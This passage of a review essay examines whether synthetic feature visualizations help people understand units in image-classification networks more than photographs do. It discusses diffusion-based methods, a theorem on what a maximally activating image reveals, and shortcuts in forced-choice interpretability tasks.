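People were right 58.4% of the time with the accentuated image, 55.9% with the photograph and 50.3% with no explanation. Under the know-or-guess model, they knew about 17%, 12% and 1% of the answers. The 1% figure shows that matching the queries for similarity left people almost no way to answer by common sense alone. Neither the 2021 occlusion task nor the MACO pilot achieved this.

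*Feature Accentuation* reports p = .021 for the advantage of accentuated images, which looks impossible given its standard errors of about 5 points. Errors that large would be expected if each person had answered only one question. If everyone answered all 50, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and a lead of 2.5 points would be significant for these units. Another 50 units could still give a different result. Accentuated images were best, or tied for best, for 22 units, photographs for 14 and no explanation for 17.

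Synthetic images outperformed photographs in this experiment, but the comparison favored them. There was only one photograph, and the researchers had chosen targets that differed from it as much as possible. The accentuated image, by contrast, was made from the target, which both queries resembled. A fairer comparison would use several strongly activating photographs similar to the target, which would also show people how the unit responds to things of that kind. The experiment also left out the 2017 method, so it can't show whether accentuation improves on it.

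### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion, produce the most realistic synthetic images. They turn a text description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To visualize a unit, researchers can calculate how small changes to the text or the starting noise would affect the unit's response to the finished picture, then adjust the text or noise to increase that response.

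In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) adjust the starting noise and the numbers that encode the text. They can also minimise a unit's activation to produce a contrasting picture. Using such images, they linked sand to one unit that contributes to the label "fiddler crab". *Diffexplainer* (2024), by Matteo Pennisi and colleagues, also adjusts the encoded text. Its picture for the class "ostrich" emphasises the bird's legs.

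*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words, because encoded text is a list of numbers that nobody can read. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the network's response determines how to change the words. People get a picture and a description, and a second language model writes a report on what the pictures have in common.

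Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps showing which parts of photographs a network relied on. Participants said whether each image resembled the highlighted parts in appearance, in meaning or not at all. They judged DEXTER's images similar in meaning more often and DiffExplainer's similar in appearance more often, and they said "not at all" less often for DEXTER. They also rated DEXTER's written reports on biased networks at about 4 out of 5 on average. Participants did not have to predict a unit's response, and the image comparison did not test ordinary photographs as an explanation.

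Diffusion models also make it hard to tell which parts of a picture reflect the network under study, a problem Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised about generators in 2017. An experiment in *DEXTER* gives an idea of the problem's size. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 classes, using either optimised words or the class name alone, and counted how many activated the target. For the 15 classes whose features belong to the object, an average of 88 images succeeded with the optimised words and 86 with the class name. For the 15 classes whose features merely accompany the object, such as a typical background, the averages were 63 and 43. The optimised words therefore added little when the network relied on the object itself, which Stable Diffusion could already draw from its name, and more when the network relied on something the name doesn't mention.

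## Why might synthetic images tell people no more than photographs?

The most likely reason is that synthetic images are so unlike photographs that people struggle to apply what they learn from one to the other. There is also some evidence for three other explanations: the image that activates a unit most may reveal little about how the unit responds to other images, some units may not respond to any one kind of thing, and people may find photographs easier to understand. None of the experiments described so far was designed to separate these causes, so the evidence for each is indirect.

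Photographs did better than synthetic images in the selection task, and the two tied in the occlusion task. Some of the explanations apply equally to both kinds of image, so they can show why neither helps very much, but not why photographs did better in the selection task.

### Far stronger activations than any photograph produces

Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images almost always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. Someone who studies these images therefore sees what activates the unit far more strongly than the photographs in the experiment did.

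One remedy is to stop the optimisation early, once the image activates the unit about as strongly as the top photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried this and matched the activations, but the images looked no more like photographs than before. Their colours had much less contrast than those of ordinary feature visualizations, and they hardly resembled anything meaningful. The researchers did not use these images in their trials, but it is hard to see how the images could have helped.

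This control shows that the extra activation cannot be removed without making the image unreadable, because an ordinary feature visualization becomes readable only when its activation is far above that of any photograph. It also shows that a faint, meaningless-looking pattern can activate a unit as strongly as a clear photograph of, say, a bird, so matching the activation of two images does not match what people see in them.

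Evidence from robust networks suggests that overly strong activations are not the main reason synthetic images are unhelpful. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs produced more similar activations in an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary network. For some units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the feature visualization did. Yet in the 2023 study of nine networks, photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for the robust ResNet-50. If overly strong activations were the main problem, that difference should have been small.

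Synthetic images also differ from photographs in other ways, and a small network can easily learn to tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues trained one on photographs and feature visualizations, including unfinished visualizations from earlier in the optimisation. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly. All its synthetic training images came from InceptionV1, but it was still right 99.2% of the time on images from the robust ResNet-50. This doesn't show that the difference matters for explaining a unit, which would require looking at what happens inside the network being explained.

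### Different paths through the network

Suppose a unit in the last layer responds to cats. A photograph of a cat activates it through earlier units that respond to fur, paws, ears and so on. If a feature visualization of the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does.

They used units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because each of these stands for one known class. For every pair of images, they compared the activations in each layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the values in the layer from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

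A raw correlation is hard to interpret because any two images will have something in common. The researchers therefore placed it on a scale between two comparisons that involve only photographs:

$$s_\ell = \frac{\rho_\ell^{\text{vis}} - \rho_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{\rho_\ell^{\text{same}} - \rho_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_\ell^{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation in layer $\ell$ between photographs of a class and feature visualizations of that class. The average is $\rho_\ell^{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class and $\rho_\ell^{\text{diff}}$ for two photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualization as much like a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph. A score of 0 means that it processes the visualization no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of an aeroplane.

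In an invented example, the correlation in some layer is 0.40 between two cat photographs and 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph. If the correlation between cat photographs and cat visualizations is 0.31, the score is (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1.

Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set, across all 138 layers and sublayers, would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues instead drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs the network had mislabelled.

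The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some rise towards the end was to be expected, because the optimisation adjusts the image until it activates a unit in the last layer. But many of the layers with scores near 0 are in the middle of the network, where *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to patterns and parts of objects. A picture of a cat ought to share these patterns and parts with other pictures of cats.

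A reviewer asked whether feature visualizations score so low merely because they are unusual. The researchers repeated the photograph comparisons with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and networks label them less accurately. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same class were still processed much more alike than a visualization and a photograph were, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unusualness is not the reason, or feature visualizations are even further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The second possibility is quite plausible because NINCO consists of real photographs, and it would strengthen the case that distance from photographs is the problem.

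The measure could make the visualizations look worse than they are, because it compares a layer's values (up to 802,816 of them) position by position. An image with cat's ears and fur scattered across the frame can get a low score even if it activates the same channels as a photograph, because it activates them in different places. In the experiments with people, a unit's activation was an average over all positions, so such differences in layout didn't matter. Repeating the comparison with each channel averaged over all positions would show how much of the result is due to layout.

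A high score would not prove that an image is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would score high but still suggest that the unit responds to cows. The photographs that activate a unit most have the same weakness, and they score high almost automatically because they are photographs.

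Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different paths might explain why people do better with photographs. This is still a conjecture, because they tested units in the last layer, while the 2020 and 2021 experiments used units in the middle of the network. Researchers could calculate the same score for those middle units and check whether the advantage of photographs is smaller where the score is higher. An equally large advantage for units whose visualizations follow the photographs' paths would count against this explanation. The newer methods offer some support, since MACO keeps its images closer to the statistics of photographs and helped people more than the 2017 method did, but it also differs from that method in other ways.

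### Why a maximum says so little about a function

Even a perfect feature visualization would not show how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues proved a formal version of this objection.

Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for an image $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes an ideal visualization that supplies the exact images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the activations themselves:

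$$\Phi(f) = \big(x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}\big)$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses these four items to predict the activation for every possible image. Someone who looks at the visualization and guesses how the unit will respond to a new image is applying such a rule, even if they can't put it into words.

One rule needs no insight at all. It always predicts the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and so it is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in a class $\mathcal{G}$, there is a function $f'$ in the same class such that

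$$\Phi(f') = \Phi(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{x}\,\big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The symbol $\sup_x$ means the largest error over all images. For any rule people use and any unit they study, there could be another unit with an identical visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The class $\mathcal{G}$ can contain all functions, only those a neural network can compute, or only those that result from fitting a network to some data as well as possible.

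A second theorem covers the easier question of whether a unit's activation for a given image is nearer to its maximum or its minimum. This question is closer to the selection task. Again, for any rule and any unit whose activation varies, there could be another unit with the same visualization for which the rule gives the wrong answer on some image.

The proof uses a series of pictures that changes gradually from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$. One unit stays at its minimum for the first half of the series and then rises to its maximum. Another rises from the start, reaches its maximum at the halfway picture and stays there. The two units have the same $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, so their visualizations can be identical. But at the halfway picture, one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. If the range is from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.5 for that picture is wrong by 0.5 for both units,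 and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a network with ReLU units can compute them exactly.

Knowing more about the unit can help, but only if we know a lot more. If the activation depended on a single number and its graph were a straight line, its minimum and maximum would determine it completely. A strict limit on how fast the activation can change also helps in some cases. Knowing that the activation is a convex function of the input (its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points) is not enough, even though that is far more than anyone knows about a typical unit.

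#### Why people can still do better than chance

The second theorem is consistent with the first laboratory study, in which people who saw synthetic images did much better than chance. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a way of reading visualizations will work, but it doesn't determine how often it works. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, a person's way of reading visualizations may happen to suit a particular unit. The theorem shows only that a different unit with the same visualization could exist for which the same reading leads to wrong answers, and InceptionV1 need not contain such a unit.

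People also have information that the theorem leaves out, such as what photographs usually show and what a network trained to name objects is likely to respond to. Under the theorem, a rule fails if it is wrong about even one image, however strange, while the experiment's queries were photographs with very different activations.

Researchers don't yet know how often training produces units that mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they can't say how likely it is to learn them. They also know of no way to tell in advance whether people will read a unit correctly. They did show that someone can deliberately change a network so that its feature visualizations are unrelated to its normal behaviour.

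#### Do simpler units have clearer visualizations?

If the theorem describes a problem that matters in practice, people should do better with units whose activation changes in a simple way. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 units of InceptionV1, using the human scores from the 2023 study. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly and optimised each one for 512 steps. At each step, they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next. If the activation changed along a straight line, the gradient would always point the same way and the angle would be zero.

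People scored higher on units with smaller angles in the first few optimisation steps (rank correlation −0.36, p = .001), but the correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps. A second measure, how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight path, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02, p = .86). The researchers rightly call this evidence very preliminary, because they tried many path lengths and only the shortest gave a clear result.

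#### The same problem with photographs

The theorem alone can't explain why photographs did better. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument also applies to explanations that show the photographs that activate a unit most. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those points.

Photographs may nevertheless suffer less from this problem because they are more like the images people have to judge. If a unit responds similarly to similar pictures, its response to one picture helps predict its response to others like it. In the selection task, the natural references were often similar in content to the correct query, whereas synthetic images don't closely resemble any photograph. This explanation goes beyond what the theorem proves, but if it is right, the photographs' lead should shrink when the correct query resembles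 none of the natural references.

### Units that don't stand for one thing

Some units, such as the polysemantic unit for cats and cars, respond to more than one kind of thing, so perhaps no set of images can explain them. If such units are common, the problem may be the choice to explain single units at all.

A unit is only one way of dividing up what a layer computes. One can also take a weighted sum of all the channels in the layer,

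$$a_v(x) = \sum_k v_k\, a_k(x)$$

and ask which images make this sum large. The list of weights $v$ is called a direction. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

There is good evidence that single units match visual concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues counted how many different visual concepts matched single units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They then applied a random rotation, which replaces each of the layer's 256 channels with a mixture of all of them without losing any information. The mixtures matched fewer concepts than the original units, and larger rotations reduced the number further. If every direction were equally meaningful, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the units did. *Interpreting Deep Visual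 Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, reports a significant drop in both of the networks tested.

Units are easier to understand than random mixtures of units, but carefully chosen directions might be easier still. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites the rotation result together with evidence that networks encode a single concept through several neurons at once. One way to find such directions is dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that a few of them are enough to describe the layer's response to any one image. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), by Julien Colin, Lore Goetschalckx and colleagues, addresses the choice between single neurons and these distributed codes.

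Even if people understand learned directions much better than units, this wouldn't by itself explain why photographs help them more than synthetic images do. A unit without a single meaning should be hard to understand from either kind of image. Such units would explain the difference only if they made synthetic images harder to interpret than photographs. That could happen if, for example, a unit responds to both cats and cars, and a set of nine photographs includes both while the optimisation produces only cats or a blend of the two.

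The existing results give little sign that the unit itself is the main source of difficulty. If it were, people should struggle with the same units whichever images they see, but in both the first study and the 2023 study, they often struggled with different units depending on the type of image.

Output units have meanings as clear as a unit's can be. The MACO experiment used only output units, and images from the 2017 method still brought no significant gain, so a clear meaning may not be enough to make these images helpful.

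A direct test would take units and learned directions from the same layer and, for each, show one group of people synthetic images and another group photographs. If the photographs' advantage were as large for directions as for units, testing units instead of directions would not explain it.

### Photographs are easier to read

People look at photographs every day but have rarely, if ever, seen a feature visualization. Zimmermann and colleagues also use this familiarity to explain why participants who saw photographs agreed with one another more.

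Results from the other groups in the occlusion experiment fit this idea. Participants who saw photographs alone or photographs mixed with synthetic images made more similar decisions than the other groups did. The blurred references were also photographs, but people rarely see pictures with a single sharp square. The group that saw them made decisions less like the other groups' and was the slowest, while the group that saw ordinary photographs was the fastest of those with references. So the familiar look of ordinary photographs, not merely the presence of real objects, seems to make people faster and more alike in their choices.

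Low agreement might mean that people who see synthetic images are just guessing, but Borowski and colleagues have some evidence against this. At the end of their first experiment, they repeated six trials for each kind of reference, three that the participant had been most confident about and three least confident. People usually gave the same answer again. They were about as consistent with synthetic images as with photographs, and less consistent without references.

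These results suggest that each person interprets a synthetic image fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ from person to person. This reading is tentative because the repeated trials came from the selection task and the agreement figures from the occlusion task. The participants' consistency may also be partly due to memory, since many said they remembered the repeated trials, and they had already seen the correct answers. But remembering the answers didn't help them much with synthetic images, since their accuracy fell slightly on the repeated trials.

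In the occlusion task, people were slower and agreed with one another less when using synthetic images than when using photographs, yet they were right equally often, so speed and agreement aren't the same as understanding. In the selection task, people answered faster and more accurately with photographs, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. They might have been faster simply because the photographs contained clearer clues.

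If unfamiliarity limits what people learn from synthetic images, practice should help. The experts in the first study showed no clear advantage with synthetic images, which counts against the idea that a little experience is enough. The result is weaker evidence about long training, because even experts have seen far more photographs than feature visualizations.

Researchers could train people for several hours on synthetic images, with feedback, and then test them on new units. If people still did better with photographs by as much as before, unfamiliarity with synthetic images would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also replace the participants with a program that compares references and queries without relying on human vision. If the program also did better with photographs, the cause would have to be in the images rather than in people's habits.

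### A lead in one task and a tie in the other

Photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did in the selection task, but the main result of the occlusion experiment was a tie. Geirhos and colleagues are therefore right only about the selection task when they write that both 2021 studies found photographs more helpful. The table shows how well each explanation fits the two results.

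| Explanation | Photographs' lead in the selection task | Tie in the occlusion task |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images are far from photographs | Fits well, because people must compare them with photographs | Fits only if something offsets the disadvantage |
| A maximum says little about other images | Fits only if nearby examples are more informative | Fits well, because it limits both kinds of image |
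| Some units have no single meaning | Fits only if such units harm synthetic images more | Fits, because it limits both kinds of image |
| People read photographs more easily | Fits well | Fits only if easier reading doesn't lead to better answers |

The tie in the occlusion task may not need a separate explanation, however. In the first laboratory experiment, photographs raised accuracy to 42 points above chance and synthetic images to 32 points, so synthetic images provided about three quarters of the benefit. In the online replication, the gains were 34 and 15 points, so they provided a little under half. In the occlusion task, photographs improved scores by only 7 points over no references. If synthetic images again provided between half and three quarters of the benefit, they would have trailed photographs by roughly 2 to 4 points. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the experiment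 could easily have missed such a gap.

If the tie is real, something must have offset the photographs' advantage. In the occlusion task, people have to work out which part of the photograph matters. Synthetic images may give a more precise clue to this than photographs do, which could make up for the clue being harder to apply.

The way people used the photographs fits this account. Their choices often kept the most eye-catching region visible. Familiar pictures may have encouraged this, which would make people agree with one another without making them more accurate.

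The best-supported explanation for why photographs help people more is therefore that synthetic images are unlike the pictures people have to judge, and people have little practice relating the two. The theorem and the doubts about single units better explain why people still give many wrong answers even with photographs, especially in the occlusion task.

An experiment could separate the effect of distance from other advantages of photographs by varying the queries as well as the references. Some participants would choose between two photographs and others between two synthetic images. Half of each group would see photographs as references, and half would see synthetic images. If each kind of reference worked best with queries of its own kind, distance would be the main cause. If photographs were the better references even for synthetic queries, they would have to be easier to interpret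 or contain more information about the unit.

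## Does the forced-choice task measure understanding of a unit?

The forced-choice task only partly measures understanding of a unit. People can pick the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to, either by ruling out the wrong photograph or by choosing the one that looks more like the reference images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, removed almost all the information about what activates a unit, and participants still answered correctly in up to 60% of trials. These shortcuts probably don't fully explain why people score higher with photographs than with synthetic images, but they make a high score weaker evidence of understanding. Colin and colleagues also tried two tasks with no wrong option to rule out, but didn't use them to compare synthetic images with photographs.

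### Ruling out the wrong photograph

Colin and colleagues reproduce a trial from the 2023 study of nine networks in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can solve the trial from that alone, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating photographs have in common.

To test how well this strategy works, the researchers changed the trials for two of the nine networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at place 25,000 of 50,000, which show almost nothing about what strongly activates the unit. People who looked only for the strongly activating feature would have had to guess.

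For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both results are above chance, and the ResNet-50 result is well above it.

Elimination probably explains the surplus, since people who saw no reference images scored close to chance in the first laboratory study. But Colin and colleagues don't report a condition without reference images for these two networks, so common sense about the query images may account for some of it.

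Elimination is a legitimate way to solve the task. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes it as one of two ways, the other being to recognise the unit's preferred pattern. Someone who knows that corn leaves a unit inactive knows something about the unit, but not much, because corn might leave both a unit that responds to dogs' eyes and a unit that responds to car wheels inactive.

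### Subtracting the baseline

Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues argue that researchers should subtract from such scores what people achieve on the same network without useful references. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise measures an explanation's usefulness as the gain over having no explanation.

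Subtraction reverses the order of the two networks. Whether it is the right correction is less clear. Suppose that people recognise the preferred feature in a share $p$ of trials and fall back on elimination in the rest, where they succeed with probability $b$. The expected score is then

$$s = p + (1-p)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

With $b$ at one half, this is the know-or-guess model. With the measured baselines, the two networks come out level.

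| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with mid-ranked references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share recognised ($p$) | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27.) Subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline because its score can rise further, by up to 46 points compared with 40. The formula for $p$ accounts for this, and the reversal disappears.

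The data are also too noisy to rank these two networks. In the 2023 study, the difference between two networks had a margin of error of about 4.6 points, more than the 3-point difference between the raw scores. The 6.4-point difference between the two baselines has a margin of about 3 points if the answers are independent, so the control experiment does show that elimination works better on one network than on the other. Any ranking based on raw scores a few points apart is therefore unreliable.

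### Could elimination explain the photographs' lead?

Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so nobody has measured how well people can rule out the wrong answer with synthetic references. Doing so is probably harder, because the wrong query is a weakly activating photograph, which may well resemble other weakly activating photographs but looks much less like synthetic images.

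In a rough worst case, elimination alone would bring people to 60% with photographs, as it did for ResNet-50, and leave them at chance (50%) with synthetic images. Subtracting these baselines would cut the photographs' lead by 10 points. That would erase the lead in the first laboratory experiment, where people scored 92% with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. About 9 of the 19 points would remain in the second experiment with nine pairs of references, and in the online replication.

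The assumptions are unfavourable to photographs, because people can presumably rule out some wrong answers with synthetic images too. The 60% also comes from a different network. The formula for $p$ is more favourable to photographs than subtraction is, and puts the share recognised in the first experiment at 80% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. Still, elimination could explain more of the photographs' advantage in the best-known figures than in the others.

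More direct evidence suggests that elimination isn't the whole explanation. Photographs also led, by 9 points, when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they had nothing to help them rule out an answer.

In the occlusion task, Zimmermann and colleagues showed no weakly activating references, so this kind of elimination can't have influenced the tie. The result with a single strong image makes it unlikely that photographs lost their lead because these references were missing, although their absence could have contributed slightly.

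### A program that compares images

The other shortcut is to choose whichever query looks more like the strongly activating references. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel wrote a program that does essentially this. It receives only the images that a participant would see, with no access to the network that contains the unit, and measures how similar the images are to one another.

For the similarity of two images, the program uses DreamSim, a measure that combines features from several vision networks. Its developers adjusted it to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of references $E$. The strongly and weakly activating references are $E^+$ and $E^-$, and the right and wrong queries are $q^+$ and $q^-$. The program first computes how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

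$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

It then turns the difference between the two queries into a probability of answering correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. It is the only value the researchers fitted to human scores, and they used 5% of the units to fit it. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average probability over 20 trials.

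In an invented example, the right query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong query has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. $\Delta$ is then 0.3 for the right query and −0.1 for the wrong one, so the right query leads by 0.4. Without the weak references, it would lead by only 0.2. The program therefore chooses partly by elimination, as many participants do.

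The program's scores agree very well with people's. Across individual units in the 2023 data, the correlation is 0.80, and the researchers estimate that noise in the human scores alone would limit it to about 0.82. For network averages, the correlation is 0.98.

The quality of the similarity measure matters for single units. The correlation fell to about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.7 with DISTS, two older measures. For network averages, all three measures did about equally well.

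The program also predicted the results of the later experiment with especially easy and difficult units. The researchers had picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of the two networks. The program gave the easy units an average of 0.99 in both networks, and the difficult ones 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. People's scores were close to these values, and their correlation with the program's scores across units was 0.85.

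Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the score, with photographs as references, for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. InceptionV1 scored highest. Networks that labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, a trend the 2023 study could not establish because it covered only nine networks.

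### Is matching images enough?

A program that uses no information about units and does not infer what they detect can predict how well people will do on the selection task, almost as accurately as the noise in their answers allows.

This doesn't prove that people solve the task in the same way. If all the photographs that activate a unit show birds, the program can choose correctly because the pictures are similar, while a person can choose correctly because they recognise birds. Only the person could say what the pictures have in common. Correlations between average scores can't distinguish these processes. One would have to check whether people make mistakes on the individual trials where the wrong query looks more like the references.

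Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, made a similar comparison with an earlier program, which ignores the weakly activating references and chooses the query closest to any one of the strong ones. They report that its accuracy often reached the maximum, so matching can succeed without elimination. Its choices agreed only moderately with people's in the early layers of a ResNet-50 (up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well in later layers. People may do more than match images, or the program may have agreed with them less because it used LPIPS, the weakest of the three similarity measures.

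People can do the matching task without knowing precisely what a unit responds to, so a high score from the program doesn't show that they could tell an eye unit from a dog unit. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that networks designed to score well might do so and still be hard to understand.

Units that have learned nothing can still score above chance on this task, because the score measures how alike a unit's pictures look. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training. The images suggested that its units depended heavily on colour, and pictures of similar colours are easy to match. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became better at labelling photographs. The researchers suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes form first and later give way to more complicated ones.

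The program also gives a first test of whether people do worse with synthetic images only because they are unused to them. If that were the only reason, the program should do about equally well with both kinds of image, but it appears to do worse with synthetic ones. Its averages for the networks lie roughly between 0.55 and 0.70 with synthetic references, while its lowest average for any of the 835 networks with photographs is about 0.80. Across networks, the program's averages with synthetic references correlate with people's at 0.95.

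The comparison is loose because the score is an estimated probability rather than a count of correct choices, and the researchers didn't readjust the program for synthetic images. DreamSim was also trained on human judgments, so it may reproduce some human habits. Still, the result fits the explanation that synthetic images do worse in the selection task because they look so unlike the photographs people must choose between.

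The occlusion task rules out matching but has its own shortcut, the simple rules that need no references.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues wanted tasks in which people have to identify the feature itself. They tested six vision transformers. Two were trained with supervision on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

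The researchers tested directions rather than single units. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that performs dictionary learning, to find thousands of directions in each network. For each of 559 varied photographs, they selected the three directions that mattered most to the network's classification.

For each direction, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the same feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

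To score a click, the researchers computed a heatmap for the new photograph. Let $h$ be the share of its pixels with less heat than the clicked one, and $h_\mu$ the share with less than the average heat. The score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h}{2h_\mu} & \text{if } h < h_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{h-h_\mu}{2(1-h_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels have below-average heat, a click on a pixel hotter than 85% of the picture scores 0.75, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25.

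To score the descriptions, the researchers cropped each of the nine photographs to a small square around the point of strongest activation, then used a version of CLIP to measure how well the sentence matched these squares. Unrelated sentences and pictures scored 0.19 on average. As a second measure, they compared different people's sentences about the same direction with one another.

More precise descriptions score higher on the squares. In the researchers' example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the whole photographs, but on the squares "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261. The selection task misses this distinction between a part and the whole animal, although one example doesn't show how reliably the measure with squares detects it.

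About 440 people took part through the website Prolific. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four catch trials, and who took a normal amount of time. The table gives median scores, with click scores multiplied by 100. The second column gives scores for the same clicks based on heatmaps from another method.

| Network | Clicks | Clicks, other heatmaps | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence |
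|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised network of the same size (the base version) on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable, but the size of the difference depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. With the other method, the supervised network's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4.

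Networks whose directions respond to small areas of a picture scored higher on every measure, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks. A network's accuracy at labelling photographs did not predict its scores. Both findings come from six networks.

People's confidence about a feature was a poor sign of their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, one of the two networks on which they clicked least accurately.

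### What the new tasks still leave open

Neither new task gives participants a wrong answer to rule out, and both tasks come from a group independent of the one that ran the forced-choice experiments. But the clicking task has its own baseline problem.

Colin and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a spot of average heat. If 70% of the pixels are below average, random clicks would score 0.40 on average. People also don't click at random, and without any explanation they would probably click on the main object, as the object rule does in the occlusion task. The instructions warned participants that the feature need not belong to the main object, which may have discouraged this. The paper reports no group that clicked without seeing an explanation, which would have shown how much common sense contributes.

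The study also doesn't show whether synthetic images help, because every participant saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Participants may have relied mostly on the heatmaps, which show directly where the feature appears in nine photographs. They could have ignored the synthetic image and still scored well. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report similar differences between networks with the same kind of task, but they also showed people a feature visualization and heatmaps together.

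Using a separate group for each kind of explanation would fix this. Clicking would suit the comparison well because participants have to choose a location, and synthetic images were supposed to provide that sort of precision. Someone who believes that the dog's-eye unit responds to whole dogs might click on the dog's back, which would score badly.

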